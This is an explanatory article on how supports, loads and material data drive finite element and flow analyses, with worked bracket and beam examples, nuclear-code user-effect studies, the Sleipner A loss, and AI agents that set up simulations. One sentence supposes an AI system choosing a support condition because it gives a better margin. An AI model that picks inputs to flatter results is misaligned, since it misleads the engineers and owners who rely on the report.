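# How boundary conditions, load cases and material properties decide the result of an engineering analysis, and how to review them

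## What an engineering analysis assumes before anything is computed

An engineering analysis is a calculation that predicts how an object will behave, such as whether a beam will hold, how far a floor will sag, or how much pressure water loses as it flows through a pipe. Most of these calculations now run on computers. For solid objects, engineers mainly use the finite element method. The software divides a body into small pieces (elements) that meet at points called nodes, then solves for how far each node moves. For liquids and gases, they use computational fluid dynamics, which divides the space the fluid fills in much the same way. Both methods require someone to first describe the object, including its shape, what holds it, what pushes on it, and how strong its material is. The software calculates from that description and cannot check it against the real object, so a wrong description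 usually produces a wrong answer without any warning.

### A bracket, a pump and a wall

For example, a steel bracket might carry a water pump on the wall of a plant room. The plant's owner requires the bracket to hold the pump for twenty years without breaking or shaking badly, but doesn't specify a vibration limit or mention the pipes that will hang off the pump.

An analyst turns this into a *mathematical model*, which consists of the equations, geometry, supports, contact, loads and material data before any numerical approximation. Suppose the bracket is a single flat arm, 60 mm deep and 8 mm thick, and the pump has a mass of 120 kg centred 400 mm from the wall. The dimensions come from a drawing and the mass from the pump maker's data sheet. The analyst chooses the equations, here those of ordinary elastic theory, which assumes that the steel springs back fully and that movements stay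 small.

The analyst needs a *boundary condition* at the wall. A boundary condition is whatever the analysis imposes at the edges of the modelled region, such as a fixed support or, in a flow problem, an inflow speed. The usual choice here is "fixed", which means that the end of the arm can neither move nor turn. This assumes that the wall has infinite *support stiffness*, the force or moment it develops per unit of movement or rotation. The wall's actual stiffness has not been measured and lies somewhere between zero (free) and infinite (rigid). A softer wall would not change the bending stress in this particular arm, because the pump's weight and its distance from the wall determine that stress regardless of the wall's stiffness. But the pump would sag further and the bracket would vibrate at a lower frequency, which matters if the pump's running speed is close to that frequency.

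Where two parts touch, the model also needs a *contact definition*, the rule for how they pass force to each other: bonded, sliding, with friction, or able to separate. If the analyst bonds the bracket's back plate to the wall, the model holds the plate over its whole face, as if it were glued, although in the real plant room only the bolts can pull it toward the wall.

The loads come partly from data sheets and design codes, and partly from what the analyst expects to happen in that room. A *load case* is one set of loads acting on the structure in one stated configuration. The weight of the pump at rest is one load case, and hot pipes pushing on the pump's outlet are another. A *load combination* adds load cases, with factors that a design code prescribes, to represent loads that can act at the same time. The *governing case* is the combination and configuration, among those the analyst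 listed, that leave the smallest margin at a given place.

A *material property* is a measured characteristic of the material, such as its stiffness, density or yield strength (the stress at which it starts to deform permanently). Samples vary, so designers use an *allowable*, which is the strength a design may rely on. A stated statistical rule sets it below the average. For the bracket, the analyst takes 250 MPa from the steel standard and assumes that the workshop will use that steel. If the job included the force of the water on the pump's outlet, the analyst would also need a *turbulence model*, a set of equations that approximates turbulent motion too fine to compute directly. The software offers several in a menu.

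Only now does the mesh come in. The analyst picks the type and size of the elements, or accepts the program's defaults, and the software assembles one large set of equations:

K u = f

Here f lists the loads as forces on the nodes, u lists the unknown movements, and K is the stiffness matrix, which records how strongly each node resists being moved. K combines the geometry, the stiffness of the material, the supports and the contact. The solver finds u, and the program then derives the stresses from it. So for a linear problem like this one, every assumption described above is already in K or f when the solver starts. The software vendor usually supplies the few remaining assumptions, such as the tolerance at which an iterative solver stops.

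The last step is to compare *demand*, the load effect on a part, with *capacity*, what the part can resist. The *margin* is capacity divided by demand, minus one. The pump weighs 1,177 N and bends the arm with a moment of 471 N·m, which a textbook formula converts to a stress of 98 MPa. The capacity is 250 MPa, so the margin is 1.55. The analyst reports this margin, an engineer signs off, and the owner installs the pump.

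The requirement does not mention pipes, but if the discharge pipe presses down on the pump with 2,000 N when hot, the stress rises to 265 MPa and the margin falls to −0.06, so the steel at the edge of the arm yields. A mesh coarse enough to overstate the original stress by 5% would have lowered the margin only from 1.55 to 1.43. The *leverage* of an assumption is how far the margin moves when that assumption alone varies over its plausible range. The pipe force has more than ten times the leverage of the mesh.

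### Modelling error and numerical error

Kurowski and Szabo, in *How to Find Errors in Finite-Element Models*, give the standard way of separating these two kinds of mistake. *Modelling error* is the difference between reality and the exact solution of the mathematical model. *Numerical error* is the difference between that exact solution and what the computer returns; it comes from the mesh, the time step, the solver tolerance and rounding. (Kurowski and Szabo write of "discretization error", the part that the mesh and elements cause.) Written out:

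reality − computed result = (reality − exact solution) + (exact solution − computed result)

The exact solution depends only on the mathematical model, so refining a sound mesh shrinks the second bracket towards zero without changing the first. The computed result therefore approaches the exact solution of the analyst's model, even if that model is wrong.

One of Kurowski and Szabo's examples resembles the pump bracket. A steel plate is held by four bolts and pulled at its far edge. They represented the bolts as linear springs and refined the solution until the numerical error, measured by the energy stored in the plate, was below 1%. The peak stress was 61,600 psi (425 MPa) in a steel that yields at 36,000 psi (248 MPa). The solution also showed the bolts pulling on the edges of their holes, although a real bolt can only push. Both faults came from modeling the steel as elastic at any stress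 and the springs as able to act in tension. Once they allowed for yielding and let the springs act only in compression, the peak stress dropped to the yield value and the stress pattern changed considerably.

Refining the mesh does expose some modelling errors. Kurowski, in *Easily made errors mar FEA results*, analysed an L-shaped bracket with a perfectly sharp inside corner and got a plausible stress of 79 MPa there. Smaller elements in the corner gave 415 MPa, and the stress kept rising with further refinement. In elastic theory the stress at a sharp inside corner is infinite, so the results could not converge to a finite value. He recommends changing the model, either by adding the small rounding that real corners have or by allowing the material to yield.

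Most modelling errors give no such sign, as Kurowski says. His example is a thin round membrane, 1,000 mm across, that deflects by no more than 20 mm. That looks small enough for small-displacement theory, but the theory gives 35.5 mm because its equations leave out the way the membrane stiffens as it stretches. Refining the mesh would not correct this error.

Kurowski and Szabo hold that the only way to show that modelling error is small is to replace a restrictive assumption with a more general one and see whether the result changes. They tried this on a bracket made of the same steel. With the material modelled as elastic, the most stressed point reached yield at a load of 28,115 lb (125 kN). When they allowed yielding, the bracket carried 70,000 lb (311 kN), two and a half times as much, provided the supports were strong enough. An analyst who had taken first yield as the ultimate load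 would have been wrong by that factor, even with a practically perfect mesh.

An analyst can only relax an assumption that somebody made, and they don't discuss this limit of the method. The pump bracket's model leaves out the force from the hot pipe and the wall's grip on the bolts, so there is no assumption about them to relax. If two bolts 100 mm apart hold the bracket, the upper one has to resist a pull of about 4.7 kN from the pump's weight alone, but a model of the steel arm can't show a failure there. Leaving out a load, configuration, failure mode or physical effect that should be in the analysis is an *error of omission*. Kurowski gives a curved I-beam as an example of a missing failure mode. An analyst who looks only at stress will pass the beam, although it fails by buckling, a sudden sideways collapse.

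### Verification and validation

Each of the two kinds of error has its own kind of check. *Verification* means checking that the computer solved the equations correctly. For the pump bracket, the analyst would refine the mesh to check that the stress converges, then confirm that the forces at the wall add up to the applied 1,177 N. The analyst can do this without knowing anything about the plant room.

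*Validation* means checking whether the equations describe the real object well enough for the decision at hand, which requires observing the object itself. An engineer might bolt a bracket to the actual wall, hang weights on it and measure the sag. The Open University's *Introduction to finite element analysis* warns students not to confuse the computer's accuracy with the validity of the solution. It puts a good finite element model at about 95% accuracy, but that figure refers to solving the equations, which rest on an idealised theory and assumed material properties.

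Agreement with a test is weaker evidence than it seems unless someone has first verified the computation. Kurowski and Szabo describe a beam on two small rollers, which an analyst models as point supports. In elastic theory, a point support gives an infinite deflection. But a coarse mesh makes the beam too stiff, and the two errors can nearly cancel, so the computed deflection matches the measured one. The stresses and support forces from the same model are still worthless. Kurowski and Szabo call adjusting the mesh until the results fit the experiment a widespread bad habit, and they ask that the numerical error be smaller than the measurement error before anyone draws conclusions from the comparison.

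A test also covers only the conditions it was run under. An engineer who hangs weights on a bracket fixed to a steel frame in a laboratory learns a good deal about the bracket's arm but nothing about how a brick wall would hold the bracket.

### What reaches the reviewer

A reviewer usually receives the input file, a set of plots and a report. The input file is the mathematical model and the mesh in a form the solver can read. Judging by The Open University's list of typical outputs, the plots show stresses and the deformed shape, often with tables of how far each node moved. These results all follow from the input file, and the report describes them.

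The evidence for the inputs is usually kept outside the analysis file. The requirement is in the owner's correspondence, another contractor has the pipe layout, and the wall is on site. If anyone pulled on a sample bolt or tested the steel, the supplier may have the data. This is a problem because, according to The Open University, loads and supports are often the hardest items to represent accurately and significantly influence the predictions. With the file alone, a reviewer can confirm that the arm is fixed at the wall but can't tell whether anyone inspected the wall. The file has no entry at all for the pipe force. In a *requirements-side review*, the reviewer lists what the analysis must contain before opening the supplied model, then compares the two.

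### AI agents that set up the analysis

Software companies and researchers are now building AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little supervision, to do the work before and after the solver runs. Neural Concept's *MCP Bridge* (2026), a press release from a Swiss engineering-software company, says that running the solver is the only step in a typical simulation cycle that needs no engineer. These products aim to take over preparing the geometry, meshing it and setting up the physics. The same system may therefore choose the supports and the loads, run the solver and write the report. Until now, a second person often handled part of that chain and had a chance to ask about the pipes. With an agent doing all of it, a mistaken assumption could pass through every step without anyone who knows the site seeing it.

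A reviewer also can't tell from the file why a wrong assumption was made. The entry that fixes the bracket to the wall is the same whether a hurried analyst accepted a default, an agent copied a pattern common in tutorials, or a person or an AI system chose it because it gave a better margin. The reviewer can catch the error in every case by comparing the entry with the actual wall.

Neural Concept launched MCP Bridge in October 2026 and says it is available to its customers. It lets agents operate widely used commercial programs for design (CATIA, NX), model preparation (ANSA, HyperMesh) and simulation (Abaqus), while engineers set the goal and validate the results. The company also claims that leading organisations have already deployed it, but the customer it quotes on this kind of tool, the car-parts maker OPmobility, says only that it is "exploring" the idea.

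The simulation company Ansys, now owned by the chip-design software firm Synopsys, is further from a finished product. Its Engineering Copilot, an assistant that gives users access to engineering expertise, was already available in its main structural and flow programs in 2025, according to Synopsys. In March, Synopsys (2026) released a Mesh Agent for "exploratory use", which helps engineers fix meshing failures, and began early customer evaluations of a second agent, meant to spot set-up mistakes. In July, Synopsys (2026) demonstrated a workflow for cooling electronics that performs set-up, pre-processing and post-processing on its own. Customers were evaluating it, and Synopsys planned to make it available in the second half of the year. Synopsys reports more than 50 customer engagements for its wider family of simulation and chip-design agents, and plans general availability for the end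 of 2026. But Ilya Tolchinsky, who leads its AI products, said in an interview for LeMagIT's *Chez ANSYS, les agents IA automatisent aussi les processus de simulation* that agents that run for long periods and handle most of the set-up are still a goal. According to the article, customers haven't yet deployed the existing agents on a large scale.

Other vendors' announcements need the same careful reading. PTC, which makes the design programs Creo and Onshape, has introduced agents for design tasks but says it is "building toward" agentic simulation workflows. Siemens (2026) released a version of Simcenter in July that includes a different kind of AI. Its models are trained on earlier simulations and, according to the company, predict results up to 1,000 times faster than a solver. These models carry over the supports, loads and materials used in those simulations, including any that were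 wrong.

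## Finding out which assumptions move the answer

The pipe force moved the pump bracket's margin more than ten times as far as the mesh did. This was easy to see because a textbook formula covers the arm and someone had already identified the pipe as a source of load. On a larger job, the analyst may have fifty assumptions and a model that takes all night to run, and has to find the few assumptions that matter by testing them in the model. The procedure is to choose the quantity the decision depends on, estimate its numerical error, vary each assumption over its plausible range, and rank the assumptions by how far each one moves the margin.

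The choice of output quantity comes first because it can change the whole ranking of the assumptions. For a bracket mounted on a wall, for example, the wall's stiffness does not affect whether the bracket's arm will yield, but it may matter more than any other assumption to whether the bracket will shake.

### Estimating the numerical error

A change in the result means little if it is smaller than the numerical error, so the analyst needs a figure for that error before varying anything. *Richardson extrapolation* gives one from two meshes. It assumes that the error shrinks at a known rate as the elements get smaller. In a second-order method the error is proportional to the square of the element size h:

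f(h) = f₀ + C h²

Here f(h) is the computed result, f₀ is the exact solution of the mathematical model, and C is an unknown constant. Suppose an analyst computes a force of 98 kN, halves the element size to h, and gets 100 kN. The coarse elements were 2h across, so their error is four times as large:

98 = f₀ + 4 C h²

100 = f₀ + C h²

Subtracting one line from the other gives C h² = −0.67, and therefore f₀ = 100.67 kN. The finer mesh is about 0.7% low. For any refinement ratio r and order p, the same steps lead to

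f₀ ≈ f_fine + (f_fine − f_coarse) / (r^p − 1)

The estimate depends heavily on p. With simple elements, displacements usually converge at second order, but stresses usually converge one order more slowly because they depend on how steeply the displacements change from point to point. With p = 1, the same 98 and 100 give an estimate of 102, and the estimated error in the finer mesh is three times as large as before.

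A third mesh shows which order applies. If the method is converging at second order, halving the elements again should give about 100.5. A result of 101 would mean first order. A result of 103 would mean that the answer hasn't settled and it is too early to extrapolate.

Very coarse meshes often behave like that. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a benchmark exercise from the engineering-simulation association NAFEMS, includes a plain beam under uniform pressure with a known exact answer. One of the bending moments had a larger error with four elements along each edge than with two.

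### From sensitivity to leverage

With the numerical error in hand, the analyst can start on the assumptions. A common first measure is the *normalized sensitivity*, the percentage change in a result y for a one per cent change in an input x:

S = (x / y) · (∂y / ∂x)

The bracket's arm is a cantilever, a beam held at one end only. A load P at its tip makes the tip sag by

δ = P L³ / (3 E I)

where L is the length, E the stiffness of the steel, and I a measure of how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. Differentiating with respect to L gives 3δ/L, so the normalized sensitivity to length is 3. The sensitivity to P is 1, and to E and I it is −1. For a rectangular arm of thickness b and depth d, I equals b d³/12, so the sag has a sensitivity of −1 to thickness and −3 to depth. Taking E as 210 GPa, the pump makes the arm sag by 0.83 mm, and an arm 1% longer would sag by about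 0.86 mm. These figures hold for small changes only. An arm 20% longer sags 73% further, where the sensitivity alone would suggest 60%.

If there is no formula, the analyst can raise and lower the input by a few per cent, run the model each time, and divide the percentage change in the result by the percentage change in the input. Using the same mesh for every run helps because much of the numerical error then cancels.

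A high sensitivity doesn't make an assumption important. The sag depends most strongly on length and depth, but anyone with a tape measure can pin those down to within 1%, which leaves an uncertainty of about 3% from each. The load has a sensitivity of only 1, but if the analyst knows it to within 30%, it contributes 30%. Leverage takes the range into account. Here are the assumptions behind the bracket's margin against yielding, which was 1.55, each varied alone over a range chosen for illustration:

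| Assumption | Range | Margin | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force from the hot pipe | 0 to 2,000 N | 1.55 to −0.06 | 1.60 |
| Mass of the pump | 108 to 132 kg | 1.83 to 1.32 | 0.51 |
| Yield strength of the steel | 235 to 275 MPa | 1.40 to 1.80 | 0.41 |
| Thickness of the arm | 7.5 to 8.5 mm | 1.39 to 1.71 | 0.32 |
| Distance of the pump from the wall | 380 to 420 mm | 1.68 to 1.43 | 0.26 |
| Mesh (for comparison) | stress exact to 5% too high | 1.55 to 1.43 | 0.12 |
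| Stiffness of the wall | soft to rigid | 1.55 | 0 |

Varying one assumption at a time can miss a bad combination. A pipe force of 1,700 N leaves a margin of 0.04, and moving the pump out to 420 mm leaves 1.43, so each passes alone. Together they bring the margin to −0.01. Running the few most influential assumptions together at the unfavourable ends of their ranges is worthwhile if those values can occur at the same time.

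### Assumptions that are either in or out

The top row of that table is there only because someone thought of the pipe. In the analyst's original model the pipe force F was zero, so the normalized sensitivity to it, (F/y)(∂y/∂F), was also zero, whatever force the real pipe exerts. A program that perturbs every number in the input file by 1% would miss the pipe force because it isn't in the file.

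Many other modelling choices have no derivative either, because they can't be changed by a small amount. The analyst either allows a bolted plate to separate from the wall or doesn't, and either checks for buckling or doesn't. The only way to test such a choice is to switch it and run the analysis again, for example with the pipe force and then without it.

Switching an assumption can change the kind of answer as well as its size. In *The Effect of Code User and Boundary Conditions on RELAP Calculations*, Khedr, Adorni and D'Auria (2005) studied a small research reactor whose core sits in an open pool of water. They used RELAP5, a program that computes how water and steam move through a reactor. In their scenario, the pump fails but the reactor stays at full power, so the core depends for cooling on natural circulation, the flow caused by hot water rising.

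An earlier model of this reactor had water in the volume above the pool. When the core began to boil, about 15,700 seconds after the pump failed, pressure swings pushed water out of the top of the model and the circulation stopped. Khedr and colleagues put air above the pool, as in the real building. In their model, the circulation rose from about 17 to 55.5 kg/s when boiling began, and the flow carried the boiling out of the core.

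They also raised the flow resistance of one valve and shortened the time step, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the air space. But they trace the reversal step by step to the added air space, which kept the displaced water inside the model, and the explanation is convincing. Burtt, Shotkin and Staudenmeier (1997), in *Effect of RELAP5/MOD3.2 User Options on Calculated Results*, used a more controlled design. They kept the accident, the plant and the program version fixed and tested two of the options separately, one of them by turning off the model of how water settles into warm and cool layers.

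### Several teams, one problem

If unstated choices matter this much, competent teams should disagree when they model the same thing. Nuclear engineers, like aerodynamicists, have tested this for decades. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) defines a "user effect" as any difference between calculations that use the same code version and the same specifications for a given plant or test facility. In several of the standard problems the agency had organised, a number of users modelled the same experiment with the same code, and their results varied widely whichever code it was. An earlier review of such exercises had concluded that users have a "dominant effect" on the predicted behaviour.

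Most of the sources the agency lists are choices that a specification leaves open. Users decide how to divide the plant into volumes, which physical models to select, and what values to give uncertain quantities such as pressure losses and small leakage flows. Some users start the simulated accident before the model has settled into steady operation, and others mistype a number. The agency also warns against tuning physical values until the model fits a test, much as Kurowski and Szabo warn against tuning the mesh.

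*RELAP5/MOD3.2 Assessment Using INSC SP-PSBV1* (Bayless, Melikhov and colleagues, 2003) describes two models of the same experiment, one built by a team at a Russian research centre in Electrogorsk and the other by a team at a US national laboratory in Idaho. Both teams used the same version of the RELAP5 code. The experiment simulated a leak in a full-height, 1/300-volume replica of a Russian-designed reactor. As water escaped, the electrically heated rods that stood in for nuclear fuel began to overheat. This started after 222 seconds in the experiment, 170 seconds in the Idaho model and 470 seconds in the Electrogorsk model.

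The two input files differed in many small ways. Neither team had data for the facility's pumps, so the Electrogorsk team used typical curves for that reactor type and the Idaho team used the program's built-in data for Westinghouse pumps. The Electrogorsk team also applied a model that limits how fast water can drain against rising steam at every junction in the core and the space above it, while the Idaho team applied it at three places. The teams expected some of these differences, including the pumps, to matter little. Both teams fed measured timings from the experiment into their models, so the exercise was not blind, but their results for the overheating still differed by 300 seconds. On most of the other important phenomena, both calculations agreed reasonably well with the test.

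A larger exercise came closer to a blind one, because no measured answer existed. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for a Nuclear Power Plant* (Reventos, Glaeser and colleagues, 2011) describes how thirteen participants from ten countries modelled the rupture of a main coolant pipe at Zion, a closed power station in Illinois where no such accident had happened. To keep the analyses consistent, the organisers supplied the plant data, fixed the timing of the main events, recommended how to divide up the reactor for modelling, and provided an input file for two of the codes.

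The participants agreed on several early events, such as when the emergency tanks would start to inject water. They differed much more on the fuel temperature, and mainly on when the water would fully cool the core. The organisers attributed much of the spread to how closely each team had followed the recommendations. They also blamed differences in how the teams modelled the reactor vessel, which some treated as one-dimensional channels and others in three dimensions. The software also contributed, since two families of codes gave somewhat different cooling times even when their users were consistent with one another.

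These studies support the claim about inputs, but less clearly than the term "user effect" suggests. In a reactor code, the way a user divides up the plant is partly a choice of mesh and partly an assumption about where water can flow, so it belongs to both kinds of error. Aksan (1993) had already cautioned in *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations* that the label also covers effects with other causes. The definition also holds the specified boundary conditions constant, so the spread in results leaves out any error in the specification, which every team would share.

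Evidence from structural analysis supports the same conclusion, though there is less of it. At a 2007 workshop in Rotterdam on *shear failure*, in which one part of a concrete member slides past the next along a crack, the computed results varied more than engineers thought acceptable. According to *Organizing an international blind prediction contest for improving a guideline*, this scatter led Delft University of Technology, the University of Parma and the Dutch infrastructure ministry to develop a guideline for such analyses, which they then used a blind prediction contest to improve. The guideline addressed the analysts' choices, which suggests that they thought those choices caused the scatter.

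The ranking of assumptions also depends on who does it, which is a user effect. In the next phase of the Zion exercise, the organisers recommended a common list of 20 uncertain inputs, but the groups' own lists ranged from 17 to 55. Kovtonyuk's doctoral thesis at the University of Pisa treats this as a separate problem from disagreement over the model. Reviewers therefore need to check the inputs listed in a table of leverages, and their ranges, as carefully as the arithmetic.

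### Sleipner A

The loss of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, is the best counterexample to the idea that inputs matter more than the mesh. On 23 August 1991, contractors were lowering its concrete base into a fjord to prepare for fitting the deck. The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells with small triangular spaces, called tricells, between them. The tricells were open at the top and filled with water, so their walls had to hold back the full pressure of the fjord. One of those walls failed under about 65 m of water. The base sank within 18 minutes, and the total loss was about $700 million.

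The operator, Statoil, published its findings that October. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that the designers had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements. Where the wall failed, the model gave shear forces, which act across the thickness of the wall, of only 53% of the correct values. This is an underestimate of 47%, though NAFEMS gives a figure of about 45%.

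The designers had modelled the whole structure at once, and the computers of the time limited them to a coarse mesh. NAFEMS repeated the calculation on a simplified tricell with distorted elements like the original's. The shear was wrong by 48% at the point where the program calculates stress inside the element, and by 62% if the engineer took that value as the peak at the end of the wall. An engineer can work out the correct shear by hand in a minute, because under uniform pressure each end of the wall carries half the load.

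This was numerical error in the strict sense. Even with correct loads and supports, the analysis would have given about half the true shear, and few inputs can change a result that much.

A better mesh alone would not have saved the platform, however. Statoil's investigators also found that the designers had detailed the steel reinforcement in the corners badly and had never designed the joint between the walls separately. They concluded that correct forces would still not have led to a correct design. Ivar (1997), in *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, likewise attributes the accident to two simultaneous errors, the inaccurate finite element analysis and the reinforcement.

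Engineers from the University of Toronto later argued that the designers had also overestimated the strength of the wall. The 1977 Norwegian concrete code, which the designers used, gives a wall extra shear strength when it is also being compressed along its length. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, argue that this allowance was far too large. By the code's formula, the wall should have failed at 120 m of water, almost twice the depth at which it did. Selby, Vecchio and Collins (1997), in *The Failure of an Offshore Platform*, had already called the related American rules "very unconservative".

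The wall needed to withstand a depth of 70 m, or 105 m with a safety factor of 1.5. With the correct shear force and the code's formula, the predicted failure depth is 120 m, so the wall passes. With the true strength but only 53% of the shear force, the predicted depth is about 123 m (65 divided by 0.53), so the wall also passes. This second figure is rough because it assumes that shear rises in proportion to depth and that the strength stays the same. Either error alone could have hidden the weakness.

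The reinforcement details also affected the wall's strength. Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall could have withstood about 20 m more water if the designers had extended the *stirrups*, the small bars that tie the two faces of a wall together, further up. Making certain bars across the joint about half a metre longer would have had a similar effect. With either change, the base would have survived the deck-fitting at 70 m, though not with the required safety factor.

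The Toronto team worked for the firm that had designed the structure. It already knew the depth of the failure when it ran its model, so its first result of 62 m, close to the estimated 65 m, was not a blind prediction. Statoil had already concluded from a different investigation that correct forces would not have been enough, so the broader point is better supported than the exact split between the errors.

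### When to suspect the mesh first

The tricell wall had three features that make numerical error likely to dominate: a coarse mesh, a *stress singularity* at one end of the critical section, and a design force calculated from local stresses. A singularity is a point of infinite stress, like the sharp corner in Kurowski's L-shaped bracket, so Richardson extrapolation has no finite value to estimate there. If the analyst keeps the sharp corner, they have to base the decision on a quantity that remains finite, such as the total force across the section.

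Quantities that depend on local gradients are the least reliable, even without a sharp corner. NAFEMS calculated the bending moment in its plain beam by adding up the computed stresses across the middle section. With two elements along each edge, the moment was a third of the exact value, and it took 32 to bring the error below 5%. In the fuller model of the tricell, where the section runs into the corner, the shear still differed by about 20% on the finest mesh, depending on which side of the section the stresses came from.

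The same models gave the exact shear on every mesh when NAFEMS calculated it from the forces at the nodes, which always balance the applied load. A reviewer should therefore ask how the analyst extracted any reported force or moment, and compare it with the applied load.

In time-dependent calculations, the time step needs checking as carefully as the mesh. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a comparison of RELAP5 on different computers that found substantial differences in pressure, flow and temperature. The possible causes were the compiler's optimisation settings, the maximum time step and the precision of the machines. The differences fell within acceptable limits when some of the machines ran unoptimised versions and the maximum step was about 0.125 seconds. An analyst can check whether the time step affects the result by halving it and running the case again, before examining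 the physical assumptions.

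## Supports: how rigid, and in which directions

Once the analyst has shown that the mesh and time step are good enough, the supports are usually the first physical assumption worth testing. At any support, a structure could move in three directions and turn about three axes. For each motion, the analyst decides whether the surroundings prevent it, allow it or resist it like a spring. A "fixed" support prevents all six motions, while a "pinned" support holds the structure in place but lets it turn.

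### A beam between two walls

Suppose a steel beam spans L = 6 m between two walls and carries a uniform load w of 10 kN per metre. Each wall resists the turning of the beam's end with a rotational stiffness k. If the ends could turn freely, the load would rotate each of them by wL³/(24EI). The moment M that the walls apply turns them back by ML/(2EI). The wall's moment is k times the rotation that remains, so

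M/k = wL³/(24EI) − ML/(2EI)

Solving for M gives the moment at each end, and equilibrium then gives the moment at midspan:

M_end = (wL²/12) / (1 + 2EI/(kL))

M_mid = wL²/8 − M_end

The wall's stiffness affects the results only through the ratio kL/EI, which compares it with the beam's own stiffness. The same wall can therefore be almost rigid for a slender beam and soft for a deep one. In the table below, EI is 12,000 kN·m², roughly the value for a steel I-beam 270 mm deep, and the frequency calculation treats the whole load as permanent weight.

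| kL/EI | End moment (kN·m) | Midspan moment (kN·m) | Midspan sag (mm) | Lowest natural frequency (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pinned) | 0 | 45 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 27.3 | 17.7 | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| infinite (fixed) | 30 | 15 | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The midspan moment differs threefold between the extremes, and the sag differs fivefold. The mesh has almost no effect on these differences, because standard beam elements give the exact moments and sag for this problem with only two elements.

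Steel designers have a convention for when to treat a joint as fixed or pinned. IDEA StatiCa's *Steel joint classification (AISC)*, a help page from a structural-software company, gives the thresholds from the commentary of the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC). A joint counts as rigid if kL/EI is at least 20 and as "simple", meaning pinned, if it is 2 or less. In between, it is semi-rigid, and the designer needs a reliable stiffness value. These thresholds are generous. At a ratio of 2, a designer may model the beam as pinned although each end carries 15 kN·m, half the moment of a fully fixed end. At a ratio of 20, the designer may model it as fixed although it sags 36% more than a beam with fully fixed ends.

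For decades, engineers designed frames with flexible connections without knowing k, using an approximate method that dates from before computers and rests "more on art than science" (Gerstle and Ackroyd, 1989). It produced many serviceable buildings of unknown stiffness and strength. The method owes much of its success to the *ductility* of steel, its ability to stretch a long way after yielding without breaking. In every row of the table, the end and midspan moments add up to 45 kN·m, and the support stiffness only changes how that total is split between them. If the ends yield at 20 kN·m, they keep carrying that moment while the midspan carries the other 25 kN·m. A wrong guess about k therefore does little harm to the static strength of a beam whose steel and connections are ductile. It still gives the wrong sag and frequency, and a brittle weld at the wall could snap before the moments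 even out.

### Buckling, vibration and heat

Ductility gives no such protection to a slender column, which can buckle while its steel is still elastic. The load at which this happens is

P_cr = π²EI / (KL)²

KL is the *effective length*, the length of a pin-ended column that would buckle at the same load. K depends only on the supports. It is 0.5 if both ends are fixed, 1 if both are pinned, and 2 if the base is fixed and the top is free. For a 4 m column with an EI of 1,000 kN·m², the critical loads are 2,467, 617 and 154 kN respectively. With the same steel, the column fixed at both ends carries 16 times as much as the one with a free top. Short, thick columns yield before they buckle, so their supports matter less.

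The direction of the restraint can matter as much as its stiffness. If neither end of that 4 m column can turn but the top can drift sideways, K rises from 0.5 to 1 and the critical load falls by three quarters. A column may also buckle by twisting about its own axis. The commentary to AISC's *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (2016) lets designers take the effective length for twisting as half the column's length if both end connections stop the cross-section from warping out of its plane, and as 0.7 of the length if only one does. An analyst who knows that an end is "fixed" still has to find out which of these motions the support prevents.

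Vibration is less sensitive than buckling, but the beam's lowest natural frequency still more than doubles between pinned and fixed ends. Temperature can be more sensitive than either. A steel bar lengthens by about 12 millionths of its length per degree. If it is free to do so, heating it evenly causes no stress. If its supports resist with a combined stiffness s along the bar, the compressive stress is

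σ = E α ΔT / (1 + EA/(sL))

where α is the expansion coefficient, ΔT the temperature rise and A the cross-sectional area. For a rise of 50 K between perfectly rigid supports, this comes to 210,000 × 0.000012 × 50 = 126 MPa, half the yield strength of the steel in the pump bracket. Supports exactly as stiff as the bar itself would halve the stress. A 6 m bar only needs room to grow by 3.6 mm for it to disappear.

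An analyst can easily overlook this in the beam between the walls. Under its vertical load, an ordinary linear analysis gives the same moments and sag whether or not one end can slide along the beam's axis. The analyst might hold both ends out of habit, see no change in the results, and leave the file that way. If someone later adds a summer temperature to the file, the restraint produces the full 126 MPa.

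### Why no single choice is conservative

When a support is uncertain, engineers often pick the *conservative* assumption, the one that errs on the safe side. Which assumption is conservative depends on the result being checked. Pinned ends overstate the beam's sag and midspan moment, but they give zero moment at the walls, so a designer who relies on them may make the end connections too weak. Rigid ends give the highest thermal stress, but they overstate a column's strength.

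Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, makes the general point that each check has its own worst combination of uncertain inputs, and two checks may not share one. If they don't, no single set of inputs can be conservative for both, so the analyst has to find the worst case separately for stress, sag, buckling and so on.

Even testing both extremes can miss a problem that occurs between them. Suppose the beam supports a machine that runs at 450 revolutions per minute, or 7.5 Hz. The beam's lowest frequency is 4.7 Hz in the pinned model and 10.7 Hz in the fixed model, both well away from the machine's. But at kL/EI = 6, an ordinary stiffness for a real connection, the beam's frequency is also 7.5 Hz, and the machine would shake it at resonance.

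### An AI pipeline and a shelf bracket

Wilke, an engineer at the University of the Witwatersrand, tested how far AI agents could take an analysis on their own. He gave nine agents running on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 a single photograph of a steel L-bracket held against a wall, with no drawing, measurements or description. The agents estimated the dimensions, guessed the type of steel and the load, built the mesh, ran seven analyses and wrote a report. This took 22 minutes and cost about a dollar. Wilke published the first run without corrections.

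The agents decided that the bracket held up a domestic shelf and would carry 200 N spread along its horizontal arm. Because they couldn't tell what the wall was made of, they tried three versions of the support:

| Support | Peak stress (MPa) | Largest deflection (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal: all three screw holes held in place | 1,651 | 10.77 |
| Stiff: the whole back face held | 799 | 6.59 |
| Flexible: top hole held, lower two free to slide vertically | 2,024 | 11.15 |

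Compared with the nominal version, the stiff support cut the peak stress by 52% and the deflection by 39%. The flexible one raised the peak stress by 23% but the deflection by only 4%.

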